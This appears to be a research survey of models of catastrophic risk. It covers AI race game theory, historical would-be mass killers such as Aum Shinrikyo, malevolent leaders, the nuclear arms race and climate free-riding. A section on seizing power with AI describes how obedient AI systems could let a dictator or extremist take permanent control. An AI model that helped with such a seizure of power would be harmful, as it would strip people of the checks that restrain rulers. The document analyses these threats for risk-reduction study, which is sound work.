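In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and never see what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms observe each other. Each firm advances its technology at a steady speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends all profits. While the risk is small compared with the gain from advancing, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. Once the risk is large enough, it prefers to stop if its rival also stops, as in a stag hunt.

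If each firm immediately sees the other stop, they never pass the point where this change occurs. A firm that halts there knows that its rival will notice and, having nobody left to race against, will also want to halt. The firms still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but they avoid disaster. If they learn of a halt too slowly, however, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

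Whether firms stop racing also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, both an immediate halt and a race to the end are possible, and when it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. Better monitoring can be harmful when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. This temptation disappears only when detection is very fast.

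Information thus has a very different effect than in Armstrong and colleagues' older model, but the two models deal with different kinds of information. In the older model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and so how much risk they need to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped, so they can reward its restraint by holding back themselves.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can speed up, slow down and pause at will while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of top speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Suppose two equal firms' profits grow at a rate *k* when both race and at *gk* when both keep pace with safety research. Racing then adds (1 − *g*)*k* to the growth rate. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, the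 firms do better by keeping pace together only if that risk exceeds (1 − *g*)*k*. With *k* at 10 percent and safety research advancing at half of top speed, the risk must exceed 5 percent a year.

This threshold affects whether the race counts as a coordination failure. At a risk of 4 percent a year, both firms would rather race, although the chance of disaster over a decade would be about one in three. Neither firm would gain from an agreement, and the danger to everyone else is an externality, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, and when it is high, only pacing can. Patience and faster safety research also favor pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress until release can gain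 a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Other models are more pessimistic about warnings. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players would suffer equally from a catastrophe whichever of them caused it. The harm therefore doesn't affect a player's choice between going first and going second, so greater danger does not slow the race. The models reach different conclusions because they differ on whether one side's restraint makes disaster less likely. It does if the other side responds by holding back, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, but not if the rival would go ahead regardless. Roussel (2026) argues more optimistically in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

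Some of the pessimism follows from how the modelers define the players' aims. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a security payoff equal to its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's. A country that pauses alone then always loses, and safety falls to the lowest workable level. The coefficient works much like enmity, but the payoff has no term for a shared disaster, so the players have no selfish reason to fear one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the motives for speed more carefully, into impatience, the risk that a developer imposes on others, and the contest itself. Developers would still be impatient if the contest ended. The paper also reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

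### The levers in each model

| Model | What makes the danger grow | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Many people with destructive means | More capable people, or a higher yearly chance that each causes a catastrophe | Limits on access, better defenses, screening, safer designs |
| Chain of steps to an attack | Fewer or easier steps | Making the hardest step harder, watching powerful insiders |
| Well-meaning people acting alone | More people able to act, noisier judgments | Joint decisions, higher thresholds for acting |
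| Race with a single choice | More enmity, usually more teams, bigger rewards for cutting corners | Shared winnings, mergers, technical paths where haste gains little |
| Race with the option to stop | Slow detection, distrust, hidden progress | Monitoring, trust, faster safety research |

Reducing the number of actors helps in nearly every row, but the relevant actors differ between models. Sotos's *E* runs to tens or hundreds of thousands, and a government could lower it by restricting materials or training. The *n* in a race may be two or five, and it falls when competitors merge. A merger does little about malicious individuals outside the race. It also concentrates resources in fewer actors, who, according to the risk chain, would be the most capable if they turned malicious.

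The effect of evidence of danger also depends on the cause of the risk. Strong evidence that an action would be terrible deters well-meaning people, who act only because they underestimate the harm. It may persuade two racing firms to slow down if each can see what the other does. But it attracts people who want a catastrophe, because it shows them that the action would cause one.

The models' implications conflict most over openness. Firms that want to reassure each other have to reveal something about their progress, and in the race models it helps to reveal whether they have stopped. Revealing how they achieved their results may enable more people to misuse those results, and revealing how far ahead or behind they are may give a close rival a reason to take more risks. A monitoring system based on all these models would report each firm's conduct quickly and disclose as little as possible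 about the firm's methods.

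## Case histories of people who sought mass harm

Models of malicious use require an estimate of how many people would cause a catastrophe if they could, and case histories are the main evidence for it. Cults, militant environmentalists and lone killers have expressed a wish for destruction on a huge scale, but none came close to achieving it. The leaders of the largest nuclear powers have had the means to end civilization for decades and have not used them to do so. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is, and about whether a small group or a head of government is more likely to have both the wish and the means.

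### The doomsday button

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a future in which everyone on Earth can reach a "doomsday button," and asks who would deliberately push it. If the button killed everyone, the person pushing it would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Few of the actors usually called malicious meet both conditions. Governments want to survive, and suicide bombers generally die for a group that they expect to live on. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

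Torres sorts the possible agents into five classes, and also considers people who would only want to cripple civilization or rule it permanently.

| Class | Example | What they wanted or might want |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent machines | None yet | Any goal at all, with human deaths perhaps a side effect |
| Idiosyncratic actors | The two students who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 | Revenge |
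| Ecoterrorists | James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 | An end to human births |
| Religious terrorists | Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | A final war that believers would survive |
| Rogue states | North Korea | Territory and control |

Some of these classifications involve guesswork. Torres thinks that the Columbine killers would have pushed the button and that Lee probably would have. FJehn reports that one of the Columbine killers wrote in a diary about killing mankind, but a teenager's diary is weak evidence of what he would have done if given the choice. Torres found no notable group that combined suicide with the wish to kill everyone else. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997 because they believed they would board a spacecraft, but they did not try to kill anyone else.

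A later version of the list, as FJehn summarizes it, adds people with extreme moral theories. The usual example is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, which seems to imply that painlessly ending all human life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) wrote in *Existential Terrorism* that no violent group or individual outside government had yet explicitly adopted this view. In 2025 an attacker used a conventional bomb against a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. FJehn attributes the attack to "efilism," an ideology opposed to human birth, and groups it with negative utilitarianism, which makes the attacker close to a real example of this category.

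People could also push the button by mistake. If 500 people each had a button and a 1 percent chance per decade of setting it off accidentally, disaster within ten years would be about 99 percent likely. Torres uses this example to argue that accidents could become a greater threat than terrorism if such technologies spread widely.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind former yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and taught a mixture of Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied the cult, told Lawrence Shainberg in an interview for the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* that it had about 10,000 members in Japan, fewer than 3,000 of them full-time devotees, and 30,000 in Russia. The cult was wealthy and attracted scientists.

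In 1989, members of Aum Shinrikyo murdered a lawyer who was investigating the cult, along with his wife and baby. The following year the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, ran for parliament and lost. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE*, followers then tried to punish Tokyo's voters with a biological attack, which failed. The cult later sought nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. In 1994 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the town of Matsumoto and killed at least seven people. On March 20, 1995, five members who had trained in physics, electronics or heart surgery released sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

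Lifton told Shainberg that Aum improvised the subway attack after learning that the police were about to raid it. The cult had planned a much larger attack for that November, which it hoped would set off a third world war. Lifton thought the larger attack could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, or millions. That estimate assumes a competence that the cult had not shown. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the cult's failures to unchecked fantasy, the constraints of its own ideology, and capricious leadership. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek describes the cult's biological weapons program, the largest yet discovered outside a government, and concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult.

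These explanations suggest that the traits that make someone want mass destruction may also make them less able to cause it. Asahara's grandiosity made him want a world war, but it also made him a bad manager of scientists. If this is common, multiplying the share of people who want mass destruction by the share who have the skill to cause it will overstate the danger. But one cult is too little evidence to establish a pattern, and Aum's persistence is a reason to think the danger is greater, since a group that keeps trying needs to succeed only once.

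### Did Aum want everyone dead?

In Lifton's account, Aum set out to destroy the world in order to cleanse it, whereas other groups waited for the world to end. Asahara taught that killing people with bad karma was an act of compassion because it improved their next lives. If Lifton is right, Aum came about as close to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual as any organization has.

*Terror in the Mind of God* (Juergensmeyer, 2000) gives a different impression. Less than a year after the attack, Juergensmeyer spoke with officials and volunteers of the cult and with a former member, whom the book calls Takeshi Nakamura. Asahara had prophesied that people with "great karma" and those under Aum's protection would survive the final war and create a new world, and Nakamura had hoped to be one of them. Nakamura said that Asahara wanted to control Japan and "be like a king," to end with a dramatic act as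 the police closed in, and to look like a savior whose prophecies had come true. FJehn cites Juergensmeyer's work as showing that the cult did not aim to annihilate humanity.

Nakamura knew little about the leaders' plans because he had joined only two months before the attack. The officials were trying to keep the organization alive, so they had reason to present it favorably. But Lifton's interviews also support the idea that followers expected to survive. Several former members described a vision of burning cities in which a small group of believers went on meditating in a quiet corner. Followers expected to lead the world afterward.

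Both accounts therefore imply that Aum would probably not have pressed a button that killed everyone. But a world war that spared only a few thousand believers would still easily exceed Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of humanity. Whether a group wants to leave survivors matters more for predicting how it would behave. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with its own enlightened members. A group with that plan has to avoid any method that would leave the Earth uninhabitable.

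The replacement test also gives different results for the leader and the followers. Few people in Asahara's place would have tried to start a world war. But Nakamura joined during a difficult time at work and at home because he wanted a fairer society and a more personal religion. Most ordinary members did not know about the weapons. Many people want the things Nakamura wanted, so the cult needed only one very unusual person, as its leader.

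### The trouble with "apocalyptic terrorism"

It is unclear whether belief in a coming apocalypse made Aum dangerous, because some of the cult's theology may have come after its violence. According to Fair Observer, Asahara changed a doctrine about guiding the spirits of the dead after an accidental death in the cult and a murder that followed, and the changed doctrine then served to justify killing. Lifton, however, believes that Asahara was a megalomaniac with visions of doom from the beginning.

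Meggitt, in *The study of terrorism and the problem of "apocalyptic"*, objects to the label "apocalyptic" in general. Some researchers use it to mean merely catastrophic, while others mean a connection with ancient religious texts. They often assume that such beliefs govern everything a group does, yet some groups are most violent when the beliefs are fading and members are leaving. Many believers in an imminent end, such as Jehovah's Witnesses, are peaceful. Meggitt also criticizes a scholar who emphasized a verse from the Book of Revelation in the manifesto of Anders Breivik, who carried out a massacre in Norway in 2011. The 1,518-page manifesto quotes Revelation only once.

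Meggitt uses the term "pale horse syndrome" for a readiness to see existential threats where there are none. Two articles by Torres from the same year illustrate the problem. One lists the Islamic State among movements that advocated something like killing everyone, but the other says weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's plan to control the Middle East.

The label can also affect policy. In 2014 the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the Islamic State had an "apocalyptic, end-of-days strategic vision" and would eventually have to be defeated. Humanities Futures' *Apocalyptic Politics* treats this as part of the rationale for American military action. *Confronting Apocalyptic Terrorism*, which accepts the label, compares France and Japan and argues that repressing such groups perpetuates the conditions that produce them. Meggitt proposed a moratorium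 on the term, but a longer article, *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, concedes that researchers are unlikely to give it up and recommends a narrower definition. That seems right, because although Asahara's prophecies shaped what Aum tried to do, a prophecy alone is weak evidence that a group will turn violent.

### Groups that could spoil a defense

Kallenborn and Ackerman looked for plausible ways in which terrorists could destroy humanity. Among eight billion people, they argue, at least a few almost certainly want to. But this is much harder to do alone than in a group, and a group needs an ideology that all its members share. Few ideologies call for the end of humanity or civilization. The groups that have wanted it had ambitions far beyond their capabilities, and Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the present likelihood of success is very low. They call their assessment preliminary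 because they drew on known cases and did not systematically survey violent groups, so they cannot rule out a group that nobody has noticed.

A direct attack on humanity differs from what has been called an existential spoiler, an attack on a measure that protects humanity from something else. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and a cult placed a sympathizer in the team sent to deflect it. If the sympathizer sabotaged the mission and there was no time for another, the asteroid would kill everyone. Much of this sabotage would take only ordinary skills. The saboteurs would not need to want a catastrophe. Radical environmentalists, for example, might wreck a project to cool the climate because they feared its effects on nature.

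Such an attack would succeed only under rare conditions. Governments can reschedule a climate summit that terrorists disrupt. An asteroid mission cannot always wait, but large asteroids very rarely head for Earth. The danger from a saboteur depends heavily on the number of defenses. If several countries could deflect an asteroid, or if many places had seed banks, one saboteur would accomplish little. When each government leaves the expense of defenses to others, a weak malicious actor can therefore become much more dangerous.

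Terrorists could also do great damage through the reaction to an attack. The Nazis used the Reichstag fire of 1933 as a pretext to take exclusive control of Germany. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that a future attack could lead frightened governments to adopt universal surveillance, which an authoritarian could later exploit. They add that if permanent worldwide tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, there are considerably more potential perpetrators, because many people have wanted absolute power.

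### Malevolent people in high office

People who want to rule the world have killed far more people than any cult, although they would not choose to destroy it. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that such leaders pose a serious danger to the long-term future. They define malevolence as high levels of at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits tend to occur together and seem fairly stable over a lifetime.

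Althaus and Baumann's main historical evidence is that Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who were directly involved in several of the worst atrocities on record, all appear to have had dark traits. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the executions of people who had plotted against him. Althaus and Baumann also cite psychological studies in which people with dark traits take more extreme risks and are more willing to support political violence. In another study, US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

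Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers "fairly weak." Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. Many studies of psychopathy use prison inmates, who differ from people disciplined enough to reach high office. Several of the cited studies measure attitudes or intentions rather than how people govern.

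### Do institutions produce such leaders?

A common reply is that institutions select these people and give them their power, so removing one changes little. Selection can be strong. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 contender in 100 is ruthless, and that in each round of a violent struggle for power a ruthless contender is twice as likely to survive as anyone else. The ratio of ruthless contenders to others starts at 1 to 99 and doubles each round, so about 24 percent of the survivors are ruthless after five rounds and 91 percent after ten. Excluding one ruthless person at the start would hardly matter if there were many others, but courts and peaceful elections could remove the advantage of being ruthless.

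Althaus and Baumann largely accept this. They agree that instability and lawlessness help malevolent people rise, and that power may corrupt people who were not malevolent before. They also think extremist ideologies have probably affected history much more than leaders' personalities. They concentrate on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for the rule of law, while few study how to keep malevolent people out of power. Their argument is partly about where extra effort would help most, so evidence that institutions matter more does not refute it.

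The argument does require that a leader's character make some difference. Althaus and Baumann observe that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. They also governed in different circumstances, however. A leader's unexpected death is a cleaner test because it changes the person but not the position. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, whose work Althaus and Baumann cite, studied leaders who died in office and found effects on economic growth, chiefly in autocracies. Growth is very different from genocide, but the result suggests that a leader's character matters most when institutions do little to constrain it.

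The two explanations are compatible, because institutions affect how often ruthless people reach the top and how much they can do there, while character affects what they choose to do. Some democratic institutions leave major decisions to one person. FJehn notes that the US president can order a nuclear strike without the consent of any adviser.

Keeping malevolent candidates out would be difficult. Clever ones can lie on questionnaires, which is why Althaus and Baumann want tests that people cannot manipulate. Experienced judges of character also make mistakes. Churchill remarked that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but added that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. The career adviser 80,000 Hours says in *Risks from malevolent actors* that work on the problem could be among the best ways of improving the long-term future but offers fewer high-impact opportunities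 than the organization's top priorities.

### Seizing power with AI

Rulers have always needed other people to fight, spy and administer for them, and those people can refuse or rebel. AI systems that did this work on command would remove much of that check. Sandberg and Nelson model an attack as a chain of steps, and this would be like removing one of the hardest steps for someone already in power.

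In the worst case that Althaus and Baumann describe, a dictator or the inner circle of an autocratic state uses advanced AI to gain control of the Earth. They imagine Hitler or Stalin with AI that reliably pursues its owner's aims and technology for copying minds into computers, so that the ruler need never die. Copying minds is highly speculative, but the danger does not depend on it, since a regime could also last by choosing its successors. Better technical control of AI would make this scenario easier to carry out, because the system would do exactly what its owner wanted. Preventing it would require limits on who can command such systems and for what purposes.

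Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that people outside government, such as the leader of an extremist group or an "erratic tech billionaire", might also seek world domination if the opportunity arose. Such a person might release a superintelligent AI in the belief that it shared the right ideology. FJehn thinks a highly destructive and accessible new weapon is much more likely to come from people working at an AI company, a biological laboratory or a defense firm than from an amateur, and that the threat from terrorists is tiny compared with that from the heads of powerful technology institutions. The argument about capability is convincing, but it is not evidence that these people intend harm.

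Someone could also seize power without unusual malice. A leader with high enmity, in the sense of the race models, might take control of a government to prevent a rival's victory and sincerely consider this defensive. A personality test would not identify such a leader, but a rule that no one may command such systems alone would apply to everyone, whatever their motives.

### What a record without successes can show

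No terrorist has ended civilization, but that alone is weak evidence against a small yearly risk. If the risk had been a constant 1 percent a year since 1945, there would still have been about a 45 percent chance of eighty years without such a catastrophe (0.99⁸⁰). The record is strong evidence only against rates above roughly 3.7 percent a year, which would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing it.

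The record is even less informative about extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a success. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore recommend studying failed attempts, but warn that a successful attack might not resemble them. Smaller attacks are also useful evidence, since survivors would remember them. Meggitt observes that few terrorist attacks in recent decades have killed more than 100 people. If many groups had been nearly able to kill millions, there would probably have been more attacks that killed thousands.

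New technology would weaken that inference. If AI coaching greatly increases the number of people who could engineer a virus, as Righetti estimates, we cannot tell from earlier attacks what those people would do. Past cases are also an unreliable guide to how many people would destroy the world if they could do it by pressing a button, because someone with no hope of destroying it has little reason to plan it, and someone who talks about it may never mean it. Technical advice might have corrected some of Aum's mistakes, though it is less clear that Asahara would have listened to it.

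The record is different for political leaders because some of them succeeded. Stalin and Mao killed millions of people and died in power. Their cases show that malevolent people can reach high office and use it for mass murder. It is still an open question whether technology could make such rule permanent.

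## Case histories of arms races and climate change, and the dispute over blame

History only partly supports the common view that the nuclear arms race and climate change are harms without villains. On this view, governments arm because they fear each other, and they keep burning fossil fuels because no country gains much by stopping alone. Stalin ordered the first Soviet atomic bomb, for example, but the world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing for 33 years after his death, under leaders of very different character. In both cases, however, some of the people and organizations involved also gained from the dangerous course and worked to keep it going.

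### The bomb after Germany's defeat

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project with a British team, wanted the Allies to have a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes Rotblat as saying that he doubted early on whether deterrence justified his presence, but could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. He kept working because he saw at least a small chance that Hitler would get the bomb first.

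Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project long before, and he resigned, but hardly anyone else did. According to the CERN Courier, few people at the Los Alamos laboratory asked whether they should continue, although Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test and three months before the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

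Rotblat recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* that many colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives. Some thought the work should stop but kept quiet to protect their careers. These motives were not malicious, but they would have applied even without the threat of a German bomb.

The military had begun to think about other targets much earlier. In *"Always" the target?*, Makhijani (1995) presents evidence, which he calls fragmentary, that senior planners already assumed a Japanese target in May 1943. In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, wrote to the secretary of war that Japan had always been the expected target. This does not prove that the German threat was a pretext. Fear of a German bomb influenced the choice of a Japanese target, since one reason for it,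 according to Groves's summary of the 1943 meeting, which Makhijani quotes, was that the Germans would be more likely than the Japanese to learn something from a bomb that failed to explode.

Rotblat wrote in 1985 that Groves had said at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the common story of Rotblat's principled departure is more complicated than it seems. But if the remark is roughly right, Groves, who headed the project, saw the bomb as a source of power over a future rival as well as insurance against Hitler.

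According to the Nuclear Museum, talks with the physicist Niels Bohr had persuaded Rotblat that the bomb would probably lead to an arms race. Many of his colleagues came to share this fear but stayed. Any one of them could reason that leaving would make no difference, and Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb. The structural explanation therefore fits individual scientists well, but it fits the American government less well, because after 1944 no rival was close to a bomb. The government could have paused without losing a race, though it would have given up a possible way to end the war with Japan sooner.

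### What fear explains about 70,000 warheads

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union were caught in a security dilemma, and both had good reasons to be afraid. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled nuclear technology everywhere, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. President Truman's main committee of scientific advisers recommended against developing a hydrogen bomb, but in January 1950 he approved the work after hearing that the Soviets could build one too.

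Fear explains the number of weapons much less well. The table gives rounded estimates of the two stockpiles. The Soviet figures are less certain because they come from outside the country.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,000 | 8,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | more than 40,000 |

Including the smaller arsenals of other countries, the world total reached about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about a third of the Soviet population and destroy most of the country's industry. If only one warhead in ten had reached its target, the United States would have needed 4,000 to deliver 400. In 1967 it had nearly eight times that many, although a large share were smaller weapons for use on battlefields or against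 aircraft.

Some of the excess came from fear and poor information. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap," a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara admitted in 1967 that the country had built more than it needed, and explained that officials in 1961 could not know how many missiles the Soviets would build later. That uncertainty reasonably explains why the program started, but not why it stayed so large as the information improved.

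Domestic interests help to explain the nuclear arms race. The American armed services competed for nuclear missions and the budgets attached to them, and members of Congress wanted contracts for their districts. President Eisenhower, a former general, warned in his 1961 farewell address about the influence of a "military-industrial complex." The Soviet Union had no private arms companies, but it had competing design bureaus with friends in the leadership. When two of these bureaus fought over a new generation of missiles around 1970, the government settled the dispute by deploying both designs. Soviet generals and engineers could bring about this result by pushing for their own projects, even if none of them wanted a war.

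Between 1967 and 1986 the American stockpile also fell by about a quarter while the Soviet stockpile grew roughly fivefold, which does not fit a simple cycle of action and reaction. The totals are a crude measure, because the United States was retiring small weapons while adding warheads to its long-range missiles. Still, fear of a growing American arsenal cannot fully explain the Soviet build-up. A wish for equal status, a desire never to repeat the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis, and the momentum of the arms industry probably contributed.

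Mutual fear explains well why the American and Soviet governments each wanted a nuclear force that could survive an attack. Ambition and domestic politics better explain why they built tens of thousands of weapons beyond that. The fall in numbers after 1986 suggests that leaders also had some choice. Mikhail Gorbachev held the same office as Leonid Brezhnev and faced the same adversary, with no world authority to enforce a bargain, yet he sought deep cuts. Their positions did differ in that Gorbachev inherited a weaker economy.

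### The free-riding account of climate policy

Climate change involves far more actors than the arms race. The standard explanation for it is free riding, since a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost of a benefit that everyone shares. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, explain why free riding is so hard to overcome. Countries provide global public goods most easily when one dominant country or a small group leads, or when a global authority exists. But no such authority governs the climate, and the two largest emitters, China and the United States, together account for only about a third of net emissions.

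A small example shows what free riding implies. Suppose two identical countries are deciding how much to cut emissions. One more unit of cuts by either country benefits each of them by 12 minus their combined cuts. One more unit of its own cuts costs a country twice the amount it is already cutting. A self-interested country keeps cutting until its own benefit from one more unit equals its cost. If it cuts *a* and the other cuts *b*, it stops when 12 − *a* − *b* = 2*a*, or *a* = 4 − *b*/3.

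If both follow this rule, each cuts 3 units. Both would do better if each cut 4, because each unit helps both countries. But if one country cut 4, the other could gain by cutting less than 3. Free riding here means that each country still makes cuts, but smaller ones than would be best for both.

### Aklin and Mildenberger's challenge

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed the evidence for the free-riding account, using quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites. They found the evidence weak compared with the theory's influence, and in many important cases found no support for the strongest claims about collective action. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and whether a treaty to limit free riding was in place.

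Some governments adopted early climate policies without waiting for others to commit. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before governments had signed any climate treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions, but the European Union still started its emissions trading system in 2005.

Aklin and Mildenberger propose that distributive conflict within countries explains the pattern better than free riding does. Climate policy creates winners, such as makers of clean technology, and losers, such as coal companies and the towns that depend on them. A government's policy depends on which side is stronger. If they are right, a treaty that punishes free riders addresses the wrong problem, and money or votes that shift the domestic balance would achieve more.

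They also argue that the two accounts often predict the same behavior. In 1997, for example, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would bind the United States without also requiring developing countries to limit their emissions. Senators may have feared that China and India would free ride, or they may have wanted to protect coal mines and car factories in their own states and used the free-rider problem as a respectable argument. Either motive would explain the vote.

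### The reply, and what the dispute leaves open

Aklin and Mildenberger assumed in their tests that if countries free ride, they will reciprocate each other's policies and do nothing unless a formal agreement limits free riding. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that standard models of collective action imply neither, and that the tests therefore provide no evidence about whether those models are right.

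The two-country example supports them. Without any treaty, each country cuts 3 units, so the Nordic carbon taxes are compatible with free riding. If one country stops cutting, the other raises its own cuts from 3 units to 4 instead of retaliating, because the remaining damage makes each unit more valuable. Even complete indifference to what others do can fit the theory. If the benefit of another unit stayed fixed at 6, each country would cut 3 units whatever the other did, although both would be better off cutting 6.

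Aklin and Mildenberger replied in the same year with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, in which they maintained, as the title indicates, that the evidence was still lacking. Their point has some force. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right that the cases do not refute free riding, because the cases are a poor test of it, but their argument gives no positive reason to think that free riding drives climate policy.

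Free riding and distributive conflict can also operate together. Suppose coal companies in one of the two countries are strong enough to block all cuts there, and the other country then cuts 4 units. If voters defeat the coal companies, each country cuts 3, for a total of 6. A binding agreement would raise the total to 8. Domestic conflict therefore accounts for half of the 4-unit shortfall and free riding for the other half, and the countries cannot reach the agreement until one of them has settled its conflict at home. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, similarly links the two problems. In its account, the costs of action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy, and the result is general defection among countries.

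### Newer tests of how countries respond to each other

A better test is whether a country does less when others do more. In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) examined climate laws in about 200 countries from 1990 to 2024 and two indexes of how strict countries' policies are. On all these measures, countries tended to do more after others had done more. On one 0-to-10 index, a one-point rise in other countries' average strictness was associated with a rise of about 0.84 points in a country's own score the next year, even after Melnick allowed for each country's steady trend.

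Melnick describes these results as correlations, not proof of cause. Cheaper solar panels or a worldwide surge of public concern could make many governments act at about the same time, which a steady trend would not capture. He therefore also looked at two American elections that changed what other countries could expect from the United States.

| Account | Climate laws elsewhere after Trump's victory in 2016 | Climate laws elsewhere after Biden's victory in 2020 |
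|---|---|---|
| Free riding, where one country's effort replaces another's | More | Fewer |
| Reciprocity or learning | Fewer | More |
| Purely domestic conflict | No change | No change |
| What Melnick found | No clear change | More |

After the 2020 election, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about seven percentage points, compared with an average of around 12 percent. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that countries do less when others take on the work. But the analysis uses more than four years of data on either side of the election, which include the pandemic and the spending programs that followed it. Melnick reports that the estimate holds after several adjustments, though these cannot remove every other influence.

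Melnick argues that governments learn from each other. If a country invests heavily in clean energy, others infer that it expects the investment to be profitable. This gives them a reason to do more themselves, even though they could free ride on the work already done. The incentive to do more outweighs the incentive to free ride when optimism about the returns is high compared with the risk of an expensive failure.

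Pledges are harder to interpret. In *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, Houser, Larsen and Greenstone divided the emissions cuts pledged by the rest of the world by those pledged by the United States. They got ratios from 2.5 to 10.8 and suggested that American policy may lead other countries to pledge cuts. The ratio cannot show this, because it would be high even if every country pledged the same percentage cut. It would be about seven if the United States produced 12 percent of emissions, and 10.8 if it produced about 8.5 percent. The high estimates are for the middle of the century, when the American share will have fallen.

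Voters show little sign of insisting that their country wait for others before acting on climate change. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries. A foreign government's promise to act increased support for ambitious policy only if the promise was unconditional. In most of the countries, people favored making part of their own country's pledge conditional on other countries' actions only if their government also made a substantial unconditional commitment. However, governments also answer to industries, whose views may differ from those of voters.

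*The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene* (Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss, 2026) models the world as two imaginary blocs and tests which game best reproduces carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2022. Each bloc learns from its payoffs whether to restrain itself or to "defect" by favoring carbon-intensive growth. The prisoner's dilemma fit well, as did Chicken, in which each side wants the other to act but would rather act alone than have nobody act. The stag hunt fit badly. The paper concludes that climate change is a free-riding problem and "not a coordination failure," but it uses that term only for games like the stag hunt, where the difficulty is mistrust, whereas the broader sense of the term also includes the prisoner's dilemma.

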